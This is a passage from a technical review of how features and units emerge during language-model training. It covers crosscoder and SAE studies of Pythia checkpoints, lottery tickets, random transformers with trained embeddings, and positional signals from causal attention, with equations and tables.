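The divergence fell quickly to low values for both single tokens and pairs. During the same period, the loss approached the entropy of the token and token-pair distributions, which is roughly what a model could achieve from frequencies alone. The loss is stronger evidence than the divergence that the model had learned only these frequencies, because a fully trained model also uses each token about as often as real text does.

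Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, provide independent support. They compared each model's prediction at each position with overall word frequencies. The two were most similar at step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B, then diverged as the predictions came to depend more on context. Initialization features dip at about the same time, though neither study tests whether the two are connected.

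For the second phase, Ge and colleagues measured how much of the activation space the features take up. Following Elhage and colleagues, they gave each feature a dimensionality:

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i · d_j)²

Here d̂_i is d_i scaled to length 1. The denominator grows when other features point in similar directions. In the pentagon arrangement of five features in two dimensions, each feature has a dimensionality of 0.4, and the total is 2, the number of dimensions in the space. If all five pointed the same way, each would have a dimensionality of 0.2 and the total would be 1.

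In both Pythia models, this total fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M it reached about 70 percent of the 768 available dimensions. Ge and colleagues infer that training first compresses the initialization features and then spreads emergent features through the space. The trend fits this account, but the absolute numbers depend on the dictionary. The smaller dictionary for Pythia-6.9B filled a smaller share of its space.

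The boundary between the phases is probably less sharp than their names suggest. Wang and colleagues trained probes for twelve properties, including part of speech and named entity type. They measured how much of the loss gradient lies along each probe's directions, compared with a probe trained on random labels. A high value means small changes along those directions have an unusually large effect on the loss. In Pythia-1B, the measure mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 for the grammatical and semantic properties.

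Together with the finding that a probe can read subject number from Pythia-6.9B at step 512, this suggests that grammatical information starts to form during the supposedly statistical phase, before it appears in crosscoder features. It does not show that the model uses the properties. The exact step may also depend partly on the training schedule, since Pythia's learning rate keeps rising until step 1,430, as He and colleagues point out.

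### Following one dictionary through training

A second method, SAE-Track, fits an SAE to each checkpoint in turn rather than fitting all checkpoints at once. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) fitted an ordinary SAE to the first checkpoint, then started each later SAE from the weights of the previous one. The model changes little between checkpoints, so each later SAE needs only a small adjustment. In their example, the first SAE processed 300 million tokens and each later one only 5 or 15 million.

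A feature keeps its index here because each dictionary grows out of the previous one. This allows the meaning of an index to change, which a crosscoder largely rules out by sharing feature strengths. Xu and colleagues looked at the passages that activated 256 random features of Pythia-410M, in layer 4 of 24, and distinguished three patterns:

- **Maintaining:** a token-level feature, such as one for "century", stays active on the same token throughout.
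- **Shifting:** a feature changes from one token to another, or from a token to a broader concept.
- **Grouping:** a feature that is active on unrelated tokens at first becomes specific to one token or to a set of related ones.

Even a feature that keeps responding to the same word can change in meaning. At step 0, one feature was active on "firm" both in phrases such as "hold firm" and in the sense of a company. By the end of training, the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies.

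Carrying a dictionary forward could create a false order. If token-level features occupied most of the early dictionary, later SAEs might have little room for new features and learn them only slowly. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure backwards, starting from the final checkpoint, and found the same overall development.

They also wanted to know whether features form gradually or suddenly, and devised a progress measure for this. For each feature, they took the tokens in context that activate it most strongly at the final checkpoint, 25 of them in their examples. They then looked up the model's activations on those same tokens at an earlier checkpoint t and calculated

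M(t) = average similarity among these activations − average similarity among random activations

where similarity is the cosine between two activation vectors. Suppose a feature for user authentication is active on "authentication", "getRole" and "password". At step 0 the three pairs might have cosines of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, with an average of 0.05. If random pairs also average 0.05, M is 0. At the end of training, the cosines might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, against 0.2 for random pairs, so M is 0.4. Three occurrences of "century" might already have an average cosine of 0.85 at step 0, because they share an embedding, and M would start at 0.8.

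Real features behaved much like these invented ones. M was high from the start for token-level features, but for concept-level features it started low, rose and leveled off. The curves were mostly smooth, so Xu and colleagues conclude that features usually form gradually.

Features for different forms of one word, such as "utilized" and "utilizing", fell in between. This is largely because many pairs of examples contain the same form, and those pairs are similar even in a random network. If 15 of the 25 examples have one form and 10 have the other, 150 of the 300 pairs contain the same form.

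This version of the measure needs a dictionary only for the final checkpoint. At earlier checkpoints it uses the model's own activations, so it does not depend on matching features correctly between SAEs. But it starts from the features of the finished model, so it misses any that disappeared earlier in training.

Xu and colleagues also found that a feature's direction keeps changing after its meaning has settled, and that most directions stabilize only late in training. They found similar results in several layers of Pythia-410M, in Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and in two GPT-2 models. In the smaller GPT-2, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training. This pushed the similarity of random pairs close to 1 and M close to zero, so the measure could not show which features were present then.

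### How regular the order is

Both studies found token-level features at the start of training, most broader features later, and large changes in feature directions. One method relies on shared feature strengths and the other on small steps between checkpoints, so a flaw in either method is unlikely to explain the agreement.

In the crosscoders, initialization features gradually weaken, whereas many token-level features tracked with SAE-Track last until the end of training. Part of the difference may come from depth, since layer 4 of 24 is closer to the embeddings than layer 6 of 12. The methods also measure different things. Xu and colleagues fixed every decoder vector at length 1, so a feature could weaken without its norm changing. For example, a feature for "century" could lose strength relative to newer features and still be the one active on "century".

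The studies also describe the pace of change differently, with Ge and colleagues emphasizing a turning point around step 1,000 and Xu and colleagues emphasizing gradual formation. These findings are compatible if many features start to grow at about the same time but mature at different rates. The activations for a concept may also become more similar for a while before a crosscoder assigns the concept a substantial norm.

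A third study supports the same general order. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) fitted crosscoders to a few checkpoints each of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B and selected the features with the largest effect on subject-verb agreement. In Pythia, the features that mattered after 1 billion tokens of training included ones for the word endings "-ans" and "-ists". By 4 billion tokens there was a feature for plural nouns for people, and the features specific to the end of training included one for prepositions and one for nouns derived from verbs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the order holds.

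It is much less certain that the more complex emergent features come later. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings correlated at 0.309 with the time at which a feature's norm peaked. This is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), but the relationship is weak, with complexity accounting for about 9.5 percent of the variance in peak time. With 100 features, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.12 and 0.48. If both quantities were normally distributed, the more complex of two random features would peak later about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no relationship.

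The sample may understate the broader trend because it leaves out initialization features, which are simple and early. Some specific features also follow the trend. In Ge and colleagues' crosscoders, previous-token features form before induction features, and features for plural nouns form before those that mark the end of a phrase between subject and verb. But the correlation is weak evidence about the order in which features form, because it relies on ratings from ten passages per feature and on when each feature is strongest, which can be long after it first appears.

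## The view that training selects from what random networks already compute

A feature that is missing at step 0 and present at step 1,000 may still come from the random weights. A wide random network performs very many small computations, and some will be useful by chance, although too faint or scattered for a dictionary to detect. On this view, training mostly finds, strengthens and connects these computations. The step at which a unit first appears is then only when it became strong enough to detect.

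### Lottery tickets

The idea became popular through the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published in 2019. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights and reset the others to their initial values. The remaining subnetwork, called the winning ticket, could then learn the task about as well as the full network. It did worse when its weights were reset to new random values instead.

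Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found subnetworks of random networks that perform well without any training of the weights. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that for any target network with bounded weights, a random network contains a subnetwork that approximates it, provided that the random network is twice as deep as the target and sufficiently wide. Suppose the target has a connection of strength 0.37. In the random network, a path through an extra neuron has a strength equal to the product of its two weights. With enough extra neurons, some path will have a strength close to 0.37, and the subnetwork keeps that path and drops the others. A second path handles negative inputs. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended the proof to attention.

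Winning tickets were harder to find in larger networks. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports finding none at the initial weights of two standard image networks, but getting better results by resetting the weights to their values from slightly later in training. According to *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021), work on language models also found matching subnetworks early in training but not at initialization. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) used a more stable training method and found winning tickets after resetting large networks to their initial weights. But these tickets led to the same region of solutions as the full training run, and they concluded that nobody could have found the tickets without that run.

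### Training only the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, looked for useful computations in random transformers without deleting anything. They froze all attention and MLP weights at their random initial values and trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the readout. In the main experiments the model had two layers and a width of 1,024, and the trained parts made up between 0.4 and 2.4 percent of its parameters. It had four tasks:

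- **Modular addition:** add two numbers from 0 to 198 and give the remainder after division by 199, for pairs that were not in the training data.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and return its value.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers digit by digit.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

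For comparison, Zhong and Andreas fully trained ordinary transformers and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes tokens one at a time. The accuracies are medians over ten runs:

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
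| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

The wide model with random layers solved every task. The wide, fully trained transformer had one imperfect score, which Zhong and Andreas attribute to badly chosen training settings.

They also tested which of the trained parts matter, again at width 1,024:

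| Task | Readout only | Token and position embeddings only | Token embeddings and readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training pairs | 47.9% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Modular addition, new pairs | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 17.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

Training only the readout amounts to fitting a linear probe to the last hidden state of an untrained network. On modular addition, this probe memorized almost half of the training pairs but performed at chance on new ones, so the sum was not linearly available in the hidden state when the embeddings were random. The frozen layers could help compute the sum only after training had adapted the embeddings to those layers.

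### How an embedding steers a random layer

A random attention head shows how such an arrangement can work. Its score for a query position with vector x and a key position with vector y is xᵀMy, where M is the product of the head's query and key matrices. Any matrix has a decomposition

M = Σ s_i u_i v_iᵀ

in which the u's are perpendicular unit vectors and so are the v's. Each pair (u_i, v_i) works like a lock and key: a query along u_i gives a high score to a key along v_i and zero to a key along any other v. A random M has as many such pairs as the head has dimensions.

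In the needle task, the final marker and its earlier occurrence are different tokens, so training can give them separate embeddings and align these with a pair of directions already present in the random head. Suppose training places the final "b" along u₂ and the earlier "b" along v₂, both with length 4, and s₂ is 0.5. The score is then 4 × 0.5 × 4 = 8. If the other markers lie along other v's, they score 0, and the earlier "b" receives about 3,000 times as much attention as each of them.

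Solving the task takes two such steps, because the answer is the value after the marker. In one model that Zhong and Andreas examined, a first-layer head attended from each value to its marker, and a second-layer head attended from the final marker to the matching value. Induction heads in fully trained models work in a similar way, although random heads do not perform induction when the embeddings are also random.

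Zhong and Andreas call this mechanism subspace selection. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 64 percent of the variance after the first random layer, compared with 22 percent in a fully trained model. The ten most variable neurons accounted for about 3 percent. The computation therefore used few directions but many neurons, unlike a sparse lottery ticket.

The embeddings for modular addition also formed circles, as they do in fully trained models. If the number n sits at an angle of 2πkn/199 for some whole number k, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and sums that differ by 199 land on the same point. Training changed the embeddings, so it built the most recognizable unit in this model, while the random layers provided a way to combine two points on the circle.

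### Where steering stops working

Embedding-only training fails when a task needs many directions at once or a large number of arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer models of width 128 to memorize 262,144 random associations. The fully trained model learned 81 percent of them, while the model with random layers learned 5 percent. The random model had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored less in each one (0.41 bits, compared with 2.88 in the fully trained model), so the number of parameters does not explain the gap.

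Language modeling was also difficult for models with random layers. On a collection of simple children's stories, a fully trained model reached a loss of 1.35, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 4 tokens. A model with random layers and a width of 512 reached 2.64, or about 14 tokens. A fully trained model of width 32 did about as well as the random model with a fourteenth of the trainable parameters. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but made little sense. Two random layers worked better than four, so adding depth did not simply give training more computations to choose from.

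Zhong and Andreas also trained embeddings to make one random transformer imitate another. The error rose sharply as the imitated network's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32, even though the imitating network was far wider.

Trained layers also contain something that random layers of the same size lack. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares frozen layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B with frozen random layers of equal width. The random layers did worse on copying and addition, and on a third task their training loss stayed at chance level for 50,000 steps.

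Freezing less of the network gives better results. In a model from *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), only the query and key matrices keep their random values. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) describes language models with this kind of frozen random attention as competitive. Selecting from random computations may therefore explain more of what attention does than of what the rest of the network does.

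### A bifurcation theory of concept emergence

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, treats the emergence of concepts as an event that one can date. The theory attaches a simple clustering model to a network's hidden states. This model has K prototypes, each the center of a round Gaussian cloud, and a shared precision β, which is higher when the clouds are tighter. Consider the state in which all prototypes sit at the mean of the data. Along a direction in which the hidden states have variance σ², the clustering loss has curvature

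(β/K)(1 − βσ²)

While this is positive, prototypes that move apart slide back together. Once it is negative, they separate. The sign changes first along the direction of greatest variance, at

β_c = 1/λ_max

where λ_max is that greatest variance. If λ_max is 4, β_c is 0.25. At β = 0.2 the term in brackets is 0.2 and the prototypes stay together, while at β = 0.3 it is −0.2 and they split. Such a split is a pitchfork bifurcation. Yang defines the emergence of a concept as this moment, when the hidden states first support a division into clusters. The ratio β/β_c needs no labels, so one can follow it during training.

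In one experiment, a small transformer learning addition modulo 97 showed grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and generalizes only much later. The ratio passed 1 around step 37, the network had memorized its training examples by about step 250, and accuracy on new examples passed 50 percent around step 8,900. Yang proposes that the clustered state becomes possible early, but the network reaches it only when weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, pushes it there. With a tenth of the weight decay, the delay grew to about 147,000 steps.

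Without weight decay, the network did not generalize within 50,000 steps, but the ratio passed 1 just as early and ended higher. The ratio alone therefore does not predict whether a network will learn the concept.

Yang also followed image networks that learn without labels. Disabling one stabilizing part of the training changed the ratio by epoch 2 but didn't change the clustering accuracy until epoch 10. This was a single run, and the thresholds were chosen afterwards.

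The "lottery" in the title comes from an experiment with SAEs. Yang trained SAEs with 2,048 features each on layer 6 of the fully trained Pythia-160M. He measured each feature's purity, which is the share of the 100 tokens activating it most strongly that have the most common part of speech among them. A feature's purity before step 200 of the SAE's 20,000 training steps had almost no relation to its final purity, but by step 1,000 the rank correlation between the two was 0.41. The purest tenth of features at step 1,000 ended with an average purity of 0.82, and the least pure tenth ended with 0.47. The purity expected by chance is 0.22.

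Yang calls this a weaker analogue of lottery tickets because the winners can be identified only after the bifurcation, not at initialization, and because they must keep training with the other features rather than succeed alone.

A more important difference for the selection view is that Pythia was already trained and frozen. The lottery determines which dictionary entry represents which pattern, but the patterns already existed. The method also does not show when concepts emerged in Pythia itself, because a clustering model attached directly to its hidden states starts above the threshold.

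### Whether selecting differs from creating

Choosing embeddings or a subnetwork is itself optimization on data. A mask over 25 million random weights requires 25 million yes-or-no decisions, and any knowledge of English in the masked network has to come from those decisions. Malach and colleagues also show that finding the best mask is, in general, as hard as training a network.

The existence proofs cover useless functions as well as useful ones. Hsu and Lai prove that a one-layer transformer with entirely random weights can approximate essentially any continuous function of a certain regularity if the input is preceded by a soft prompt, a list of vectors that they calculate separately for each function. If a random network "contains" nearly every function in this sense, that cannot explain why training produces a feature for plural nouns rather than some other feature.

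The claim that training selects from what random networks already compute is more informative when it concerns whole units. Malach and colleagues show that keeping or deleting entire neurons in a network with one hidden layer is equivalent to training only a readout on random features. Earlier work found that imitating a single given neuron this way may require exponentially many neurons or exponentially large weights. So a random network will usually not contain a finished unit of a specified kind for training to select.

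An intermediate, testable version of the view holds that a head, neuron or direction becomes a unit because it was already slightly better suited to the role at initialization. If so, a candidate's initial strength in that role should predict whether it becomes the unit, and changing that strength before training should change which candidate does. If training instead creates the unit, these initial differences should have little effect.

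Modular addition largely fits the selection account. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron's weights start as a mixture of waves with 11 frequencies, and only one frequency remains after training. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that all frequencies grow at once, and that a large initial size and well-aligned input and output waves determine which one dominates.

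Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tested this by intervention. In their networks, three to five circles usually survived in the embeddings, and a frequency's initial strength correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. Frequencies made much stronger before training survived nearly 100 percent of the time, and those made much weaker rarely survived. But a frequency didn't need a strong start to survive. When they reduced all but two frequencies to almost nothing, training sometimes revived one of the others.

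These tasks favor selection because every candidate feature is certain to be present. Any list of 23 numbers is a sum of the same few waves, but a random network may not contain even a faint direction for plural nouns. A neuron's final role also depends on more than its initial feature. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026), neurons with identical initial features end up in different roles, depending on the relative size of their input and output weights.

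The evidence from language models is less favorable to this view. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes three training runs that began with the same random layers. After training, the networks shared no previous-token or induction heads among their 144 heads. When the runs instead began with layers trained on English, they shared most of their induction heads, so the comparison can detect inheritance where it exists. However, the three runs differed in their initial embeddings, data order and tokenizer. If embeddings determine which random computations a network uses, different embeddings could have led to different heads.

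Training may instead select from what its early steps have produced. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that activity patterns at step 1,000 predict which features persist to the end of training, with an AUC of 0.80 in Pythia-160M and 0.83 in Pythia-410M. This is consistent with the finding that some lottery tickets can be found early in training but not at initialization.

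A cleaner experiment would keep all the initial weights, including the embeddings, and change only the order of the text. PolyPythias, a set of additional Pythia runs with different random seeds, already includes suitable models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) confirms that three of the 160-million-parameter PolyPythias runs start from the same weights as Pythia-160M but process the data in a different order. If initialization selects the units, a given head should have the same role in these runs more often than in runs with other initial weights.

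The next step would be to give the winning head new random weights at step 0 and repeat the training with the text in the same order. If the selection view is right, the role will usually move to another head, but it will stay where it was if a losing head gets new weights instead.

Such a test also needs a measure of chance variation. Three other PolyPythias runs were meant to have new initial weights, but turned out to have the same initial weights and data order as Pythia-160M. They still ended about as far from it in weight space as the runs with a different data order. If units appear in different places across these runs, small disturbances during training determine their location, rather than the initial weights.

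## Positional units

A language model needs word order to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", since both contain the same words. Position does not depend on facts about a particular language, so random weights could in principle represent it too.

Designers can give a transformer information about position through an explicit encoding, for instance by adding a different vector at each position. Causal attention also provides it, because later positions receive information from more tokens. But the model can use this information only if it has units whose behavior depends on position, such as a head that always attends two tokens back or a neuron that is active only near the start of a text.

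### The signal that causal attention leaks

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, derived the leaked signal for a transformer with random weights and no positional encoding. Their model had width d = 768 and 12 attention heads. They drew every weight from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.02, as in GPT models, and used random vectors as input instead of tokens. The first attention layer then works as follows:

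1. Layer normalization rescales each input vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Each entry of a query, key or value is a sum of 768 products of an input entry and a weight, so its variance is dσ² = 0.307.
3. The scores between queries and keys stay close to zero. Each head therefore spreads its attention almost evenly, with a weight of about 1/m on each of the m positions up to and including its own.
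4. The result at position m is the average of m independent value vectors. Averaging divides the variance by m, which leaves dσ²/m.
5. The output matrix multiplies the variance by dσ² once more.

Each entry of the attention output at position m therefore has variance

Var(o_m) = d²σ⁴ / m

The residual stream also contains the original input, whose variance is σ² = 0.0004. This gives the following values:

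| Position | Variance of attention output | Attention output's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0944 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.00944 | 96% |
| 500 | 0.000189 | 32% |

Step 3 is less exact than Chi and colleagues suggest. They give the variance of the scores as 0.0079, which seems too low by a factor of 12. A score is a sum of 64 products, each with variance (dσ²)², and the usual scaling divides the variance of the sum by 64, which gives 0.094. A typical attention weight is therefore about 30 percent above or below an equal share. This unevenness adds only about 10 percent to the output variance, which still falls as 1/m.

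The next layer normalization gives every vector the same overall size, which might seem to erase the signal. It survives because the mixture of input and attention output still depends on position. After normalization, entry j has variance

(mσ² + S_j) / (mσ² + d²σ⁴)

where S_j measures how strongly the attention weights feed that entry. For an entry with S_j 10 percent above the average of d²σ⁴, the variance is 1.10 at position 1 and 1.03 at position 500.

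The signal is much weaker late in a text. The variance of the attention output halves between positions 1 and 2, but falls by only 0.2 percent between positions 500 and 501. The signal also requires the tokens to differ, because the average of m identical vectors is the same for every m. Common words repeat in real text, so the variance should fall more slowly than 1/m.

Bidirectional models such as BERT have no causal mask, so every position averages all L vectors in the text and has the same variance, d²σ⁴/L, or 0.00018 for 512 tokens. Chi and colleagues offer this as the reason BERT fails to converge without positional embeddings, while GPT-style models train almost as well without them.

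### Decoding position from random networks

Chi and colleagues checked that the signal is strong enough to decode by training a probe on random networks with frozen weights. The inputs were again random vectors, so the probe could not memorize which words come first. With 512 positions, always guessing the middle gives an average error of 128 positions. The probe's error was lower than this and fell as they added layers.

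The probe was nonlinear, with a ReLU between its two layers. Right after the first attention layer, every entry averages zero at every position and only its spread changes, so a linear probe could not decode position there. Position is decodable at that point, but no direction represents it, so it is not a feature in the usual sense.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, describe a second trace of position in the same kind of network, where vectors at nearby positions are more similar than vectors at distant ones. An average over the first 10 tokens shares nine tokens with an average over the first 9, but only one with an average over the first token alone. If the attention weights are equal and the value vectors are perpendicular, the cosine between the attention outputs at positions i < j is √(i/j), which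 is 0.95 for positions 9 and 10 and 0.32 for positions 1 and 10.

They measure this with an adjacency score. Let C_ki be the cosine between the vectors at positions k and i. The score for position k is the share of pairs i < j ≤ k in which the closer position is also the more similar one:

A_k = (number of pairs i < j ≤ k with C_ki < C_kj) / (k(k − 1)/2)

The overall score is the average over all positions. It is 1 if similarity always rises with closeness and about 0.5 if the two are unrelated. If the cosines at position 4 are 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order and the score for that position is 0.83.

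Zuo and colleagues applied the score to six-layer transformers before and after training on four tasks that require positions, such as reversing a string of digits. They also scored how consistently the variance falls with position. The table gives the range over the six layers:

| Task | Similarity, untrained | Similarity, trained | Variance, untrained | Variance, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
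| Addition | 0.99–1.00 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.51–0.93 |
| Reversal | 0.97–0.99 | 0.82–0.99 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.53–0.98 |
| Indexing | 0.98–0.99 | 0.79–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Ordering | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.98 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.43–0.95 |

The token embeddings themselves score about 0.5, so a single layer of causal attention produces the pattern.

The pattern depends on the initialization. It is equally clear at σ = 0.002 and σ = 0.02, but at σ = 0.2 the scores drop to between 0.55 and 0.73. By the formula above, attention scores in Zuo and colleagues' 384-dimensional models then have a standard deviation of about 15, so each head puts nearly all its attention on one arbitrary token instead of averaging. Shifting the mean of the weights from 0 to 8 also removes the pattern from the second layer on. Zuo and colleagues write that this happens at a mean of 4, but their scores at that mean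 are still at least 0.95.

They argue that variance alone cannot explain how trained models keep track of position. In the last layer of the trained models, variance's score is close to chance on two of the four tasks and below chance on a third. In nearly every layer, before and after training, probes also predicted a vector's position better from its cosine with the last vector in the text than from its variance. But neither measure determines position exactly, and the models still solve the tasks.

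One result from Zuo and colleagues seems to contradict Chi and colleagues. In untrained networks, a probe on the whole vector did worst, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that these networks contain no information about absolute position. But the variance is computed from the whole vector, so the vector must contain that information whenever a variance probe succeeds. The failed probe was trained on texts made of the digits 5 to 9 and tested on texts made of the digits 0 to 4, so it probably learned something specific to the first set.

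Training weakens the leaked positional signal, mainly in the upper layers. Chi and colleagues trained a 12-layer model without positional encodings on web text. In its lowest layer, attention was still nearly even and variance still fell with position, but the higher layers departed from both patterns. In Zuo and colleagues' trained models, the similarity scores likewise peak in the second or third layer and then decline.

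The architecture also determines how much each position influences the output. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated this for H layers of even causal attention. At a fraction x of the way through the text, and leaving aside the residual stream, the influence on the last position is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

With two layers, a token's influence on the end of the text is 4.6 if the token is 1 percent of the way in and 0.69 if it is in the middle. Early tokens have more influence because more paths lead from them to the end. The residual stream also gives the last token a direct path, so the curve of influence by position is U-shaped. Chowdhury measured this shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model and found that it persists after pretraining. The measurement uses gradients, so it does not show how well a model retrieves information from each position.

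### Explicit encodings before training

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding. Before training, these vectors are random, so they distinguish positions but do not encode their order. The vector for position 7 is no more similar to the vector for position 8 than to the one for position 300. The vectors become useful only after some training.

Pythia and most recent models use rotary encodings instead. These split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the position. If R is the rotation for one step, the score between a query at position i and a key at position j is

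(Rⁱq) · (Rʲk) = q · R^(j−i) k

which depends on the positions only through the distance between them. Each pair rotates at its own speed, from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000.

A rotary encoding therefore makes distance available to every head from the start, but it doesn't make untrained heads prefer any particular distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that for random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. Chowdhury confirmed the consequence in the untrained Qwen2 model, where removing the rotary encoding left the influence curve almost unchanged.

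### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

Trained models with rotary position embeddings contain heads that attend to tokens based only on their distance. Barbero and colleagues found several in Google's Gemma 7B, including one that attends to the current token and one that attends to the previous token. These heads rely on the fastest rotations, while the model overall mostly uses the slowest ones, which probably carry meaning.

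Suppose all keys are the same vector and all queries are that vector rotated back by two steps. For a pair of dimensions that rotates 1 radian per token, the score at distance n is proportional to cos(n − 2). The cosine is 1 at distance 2 and 0.54 at distances 1 and 3, but it rises again to 0.96 at distance 8. A head therefore needs pairs that rotate at several speeds, so that their peaks coincide only at the intended distance.

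*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same arrangement in other models, with preferred distances from 0 to more than 500 tokens. In such heads, before rotation, all tokens have nearly the same query direction and nearly the same key direction. The words therefore hardly affect the attention scores, and the heads keep their pattern on random prompts.

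Cheng and colleagues show that the pattern in these heads does not depend on the prompt. They call the heads intrinsic to the architecture, but their evidence does not show that the heads arise without training. They also prove that gradient descent produces such heads in a shallow model, assuming that the token embeddings already lie close to a cone. They checked this assumption in pretrained models, where training may have created the cone.

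Checkpoints give more direct evidence. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, examined the product of the query and key matrices in every head of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. At step 0, all the products were statistically like random matrices. The rotational pattern typical of previous-token heads formed at the same time as the heads' behavior. When Li trained small models with penalties against particular patterns, the ability still developed, but later and by another route.

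Rotary models also keep some information about absolute position, even though the encoding gives them only distances between tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the share of variation in attention scores that absolute position explains and distance does not. In three trained models, this share was 25 to 31 percent for the first five positions and under 2 percent beyond the first 25. Switching off the causal mask reduced the overall average to between 9 and 35 percent of its original value.

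No single unit seems to be responsible for this. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, deleting the direction that best predicts position lowered the average by only 3 percent, while switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17 percent. Much of the absolute position information in these models is thus still a spread-out by-product of causal attention after training.

### Neurons and features for position

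Some neurons respond to position much more distinctly. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) already reports that many of the most important neurons in translation models track the position of a word in its sentence. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for such neurons in the OPT models, which have learned positional embeddings and between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. They calculated the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron is active:

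I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p/f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p)/(1 − f)) ]

Here f_p is how often the neuron is active at position p, f is its overall frequency, and T = 2,048 is the number of positions. I is 0 for a neuron that is equally active at every position, and log 2, or about 0.69, for one that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if I exceeded 0.05.

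Exceeding this threshold would not be enough to show that training created the neuron. If an untrained neuron receives the sum of a random token vector and a random position vector of equal size, the position vector activates it for almost every token at some positions and for almost none at others. Its mutual information is about 0.19, well above the threshold. But its active positions would be scattered at random, because the untrained position vectors have no order.

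The neurons in the trained models are far more orderly. Many are active throughout certain ranges of positions and inactive elsewhere, whether the text is an encyclopedia article, mathematics or computer code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals as the position increases. They share the same pattern, shifted by a different amount for each neuron, and all ten are needed to cover the 2,048 positions. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no such oscillating neurons and rely on coarser ones.

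The oscillating neurons form late in training. Voita and colleagues trained their own network with the 125-million-parameter design and examined it after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. It had strongly positional neurons at all three points, but oscillating ones only at the last. The experiment didn't include the untrained network, so it doesn't show when the strongly positional neurons first appeared.

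A second model, trained without positional encoding, also had many strongly positional neurons after 300,000 batches, though none oscillated. Its only source of positional information was causal attention. Training had evidently concentrated that diffuse signal in individual neurons, which the next matrix can use directly.

Sparse autoencoders also find positional features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that is active on the first token of a passage, whether that token is "Every", "Fred" or "Buy". Its token entropy is 6.32 bits, as high as if its activations were spread evenly over about 80 different tokens. The feature tracks only position, but its high entropy and easy description would make it look abstract.

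### Learning to use position

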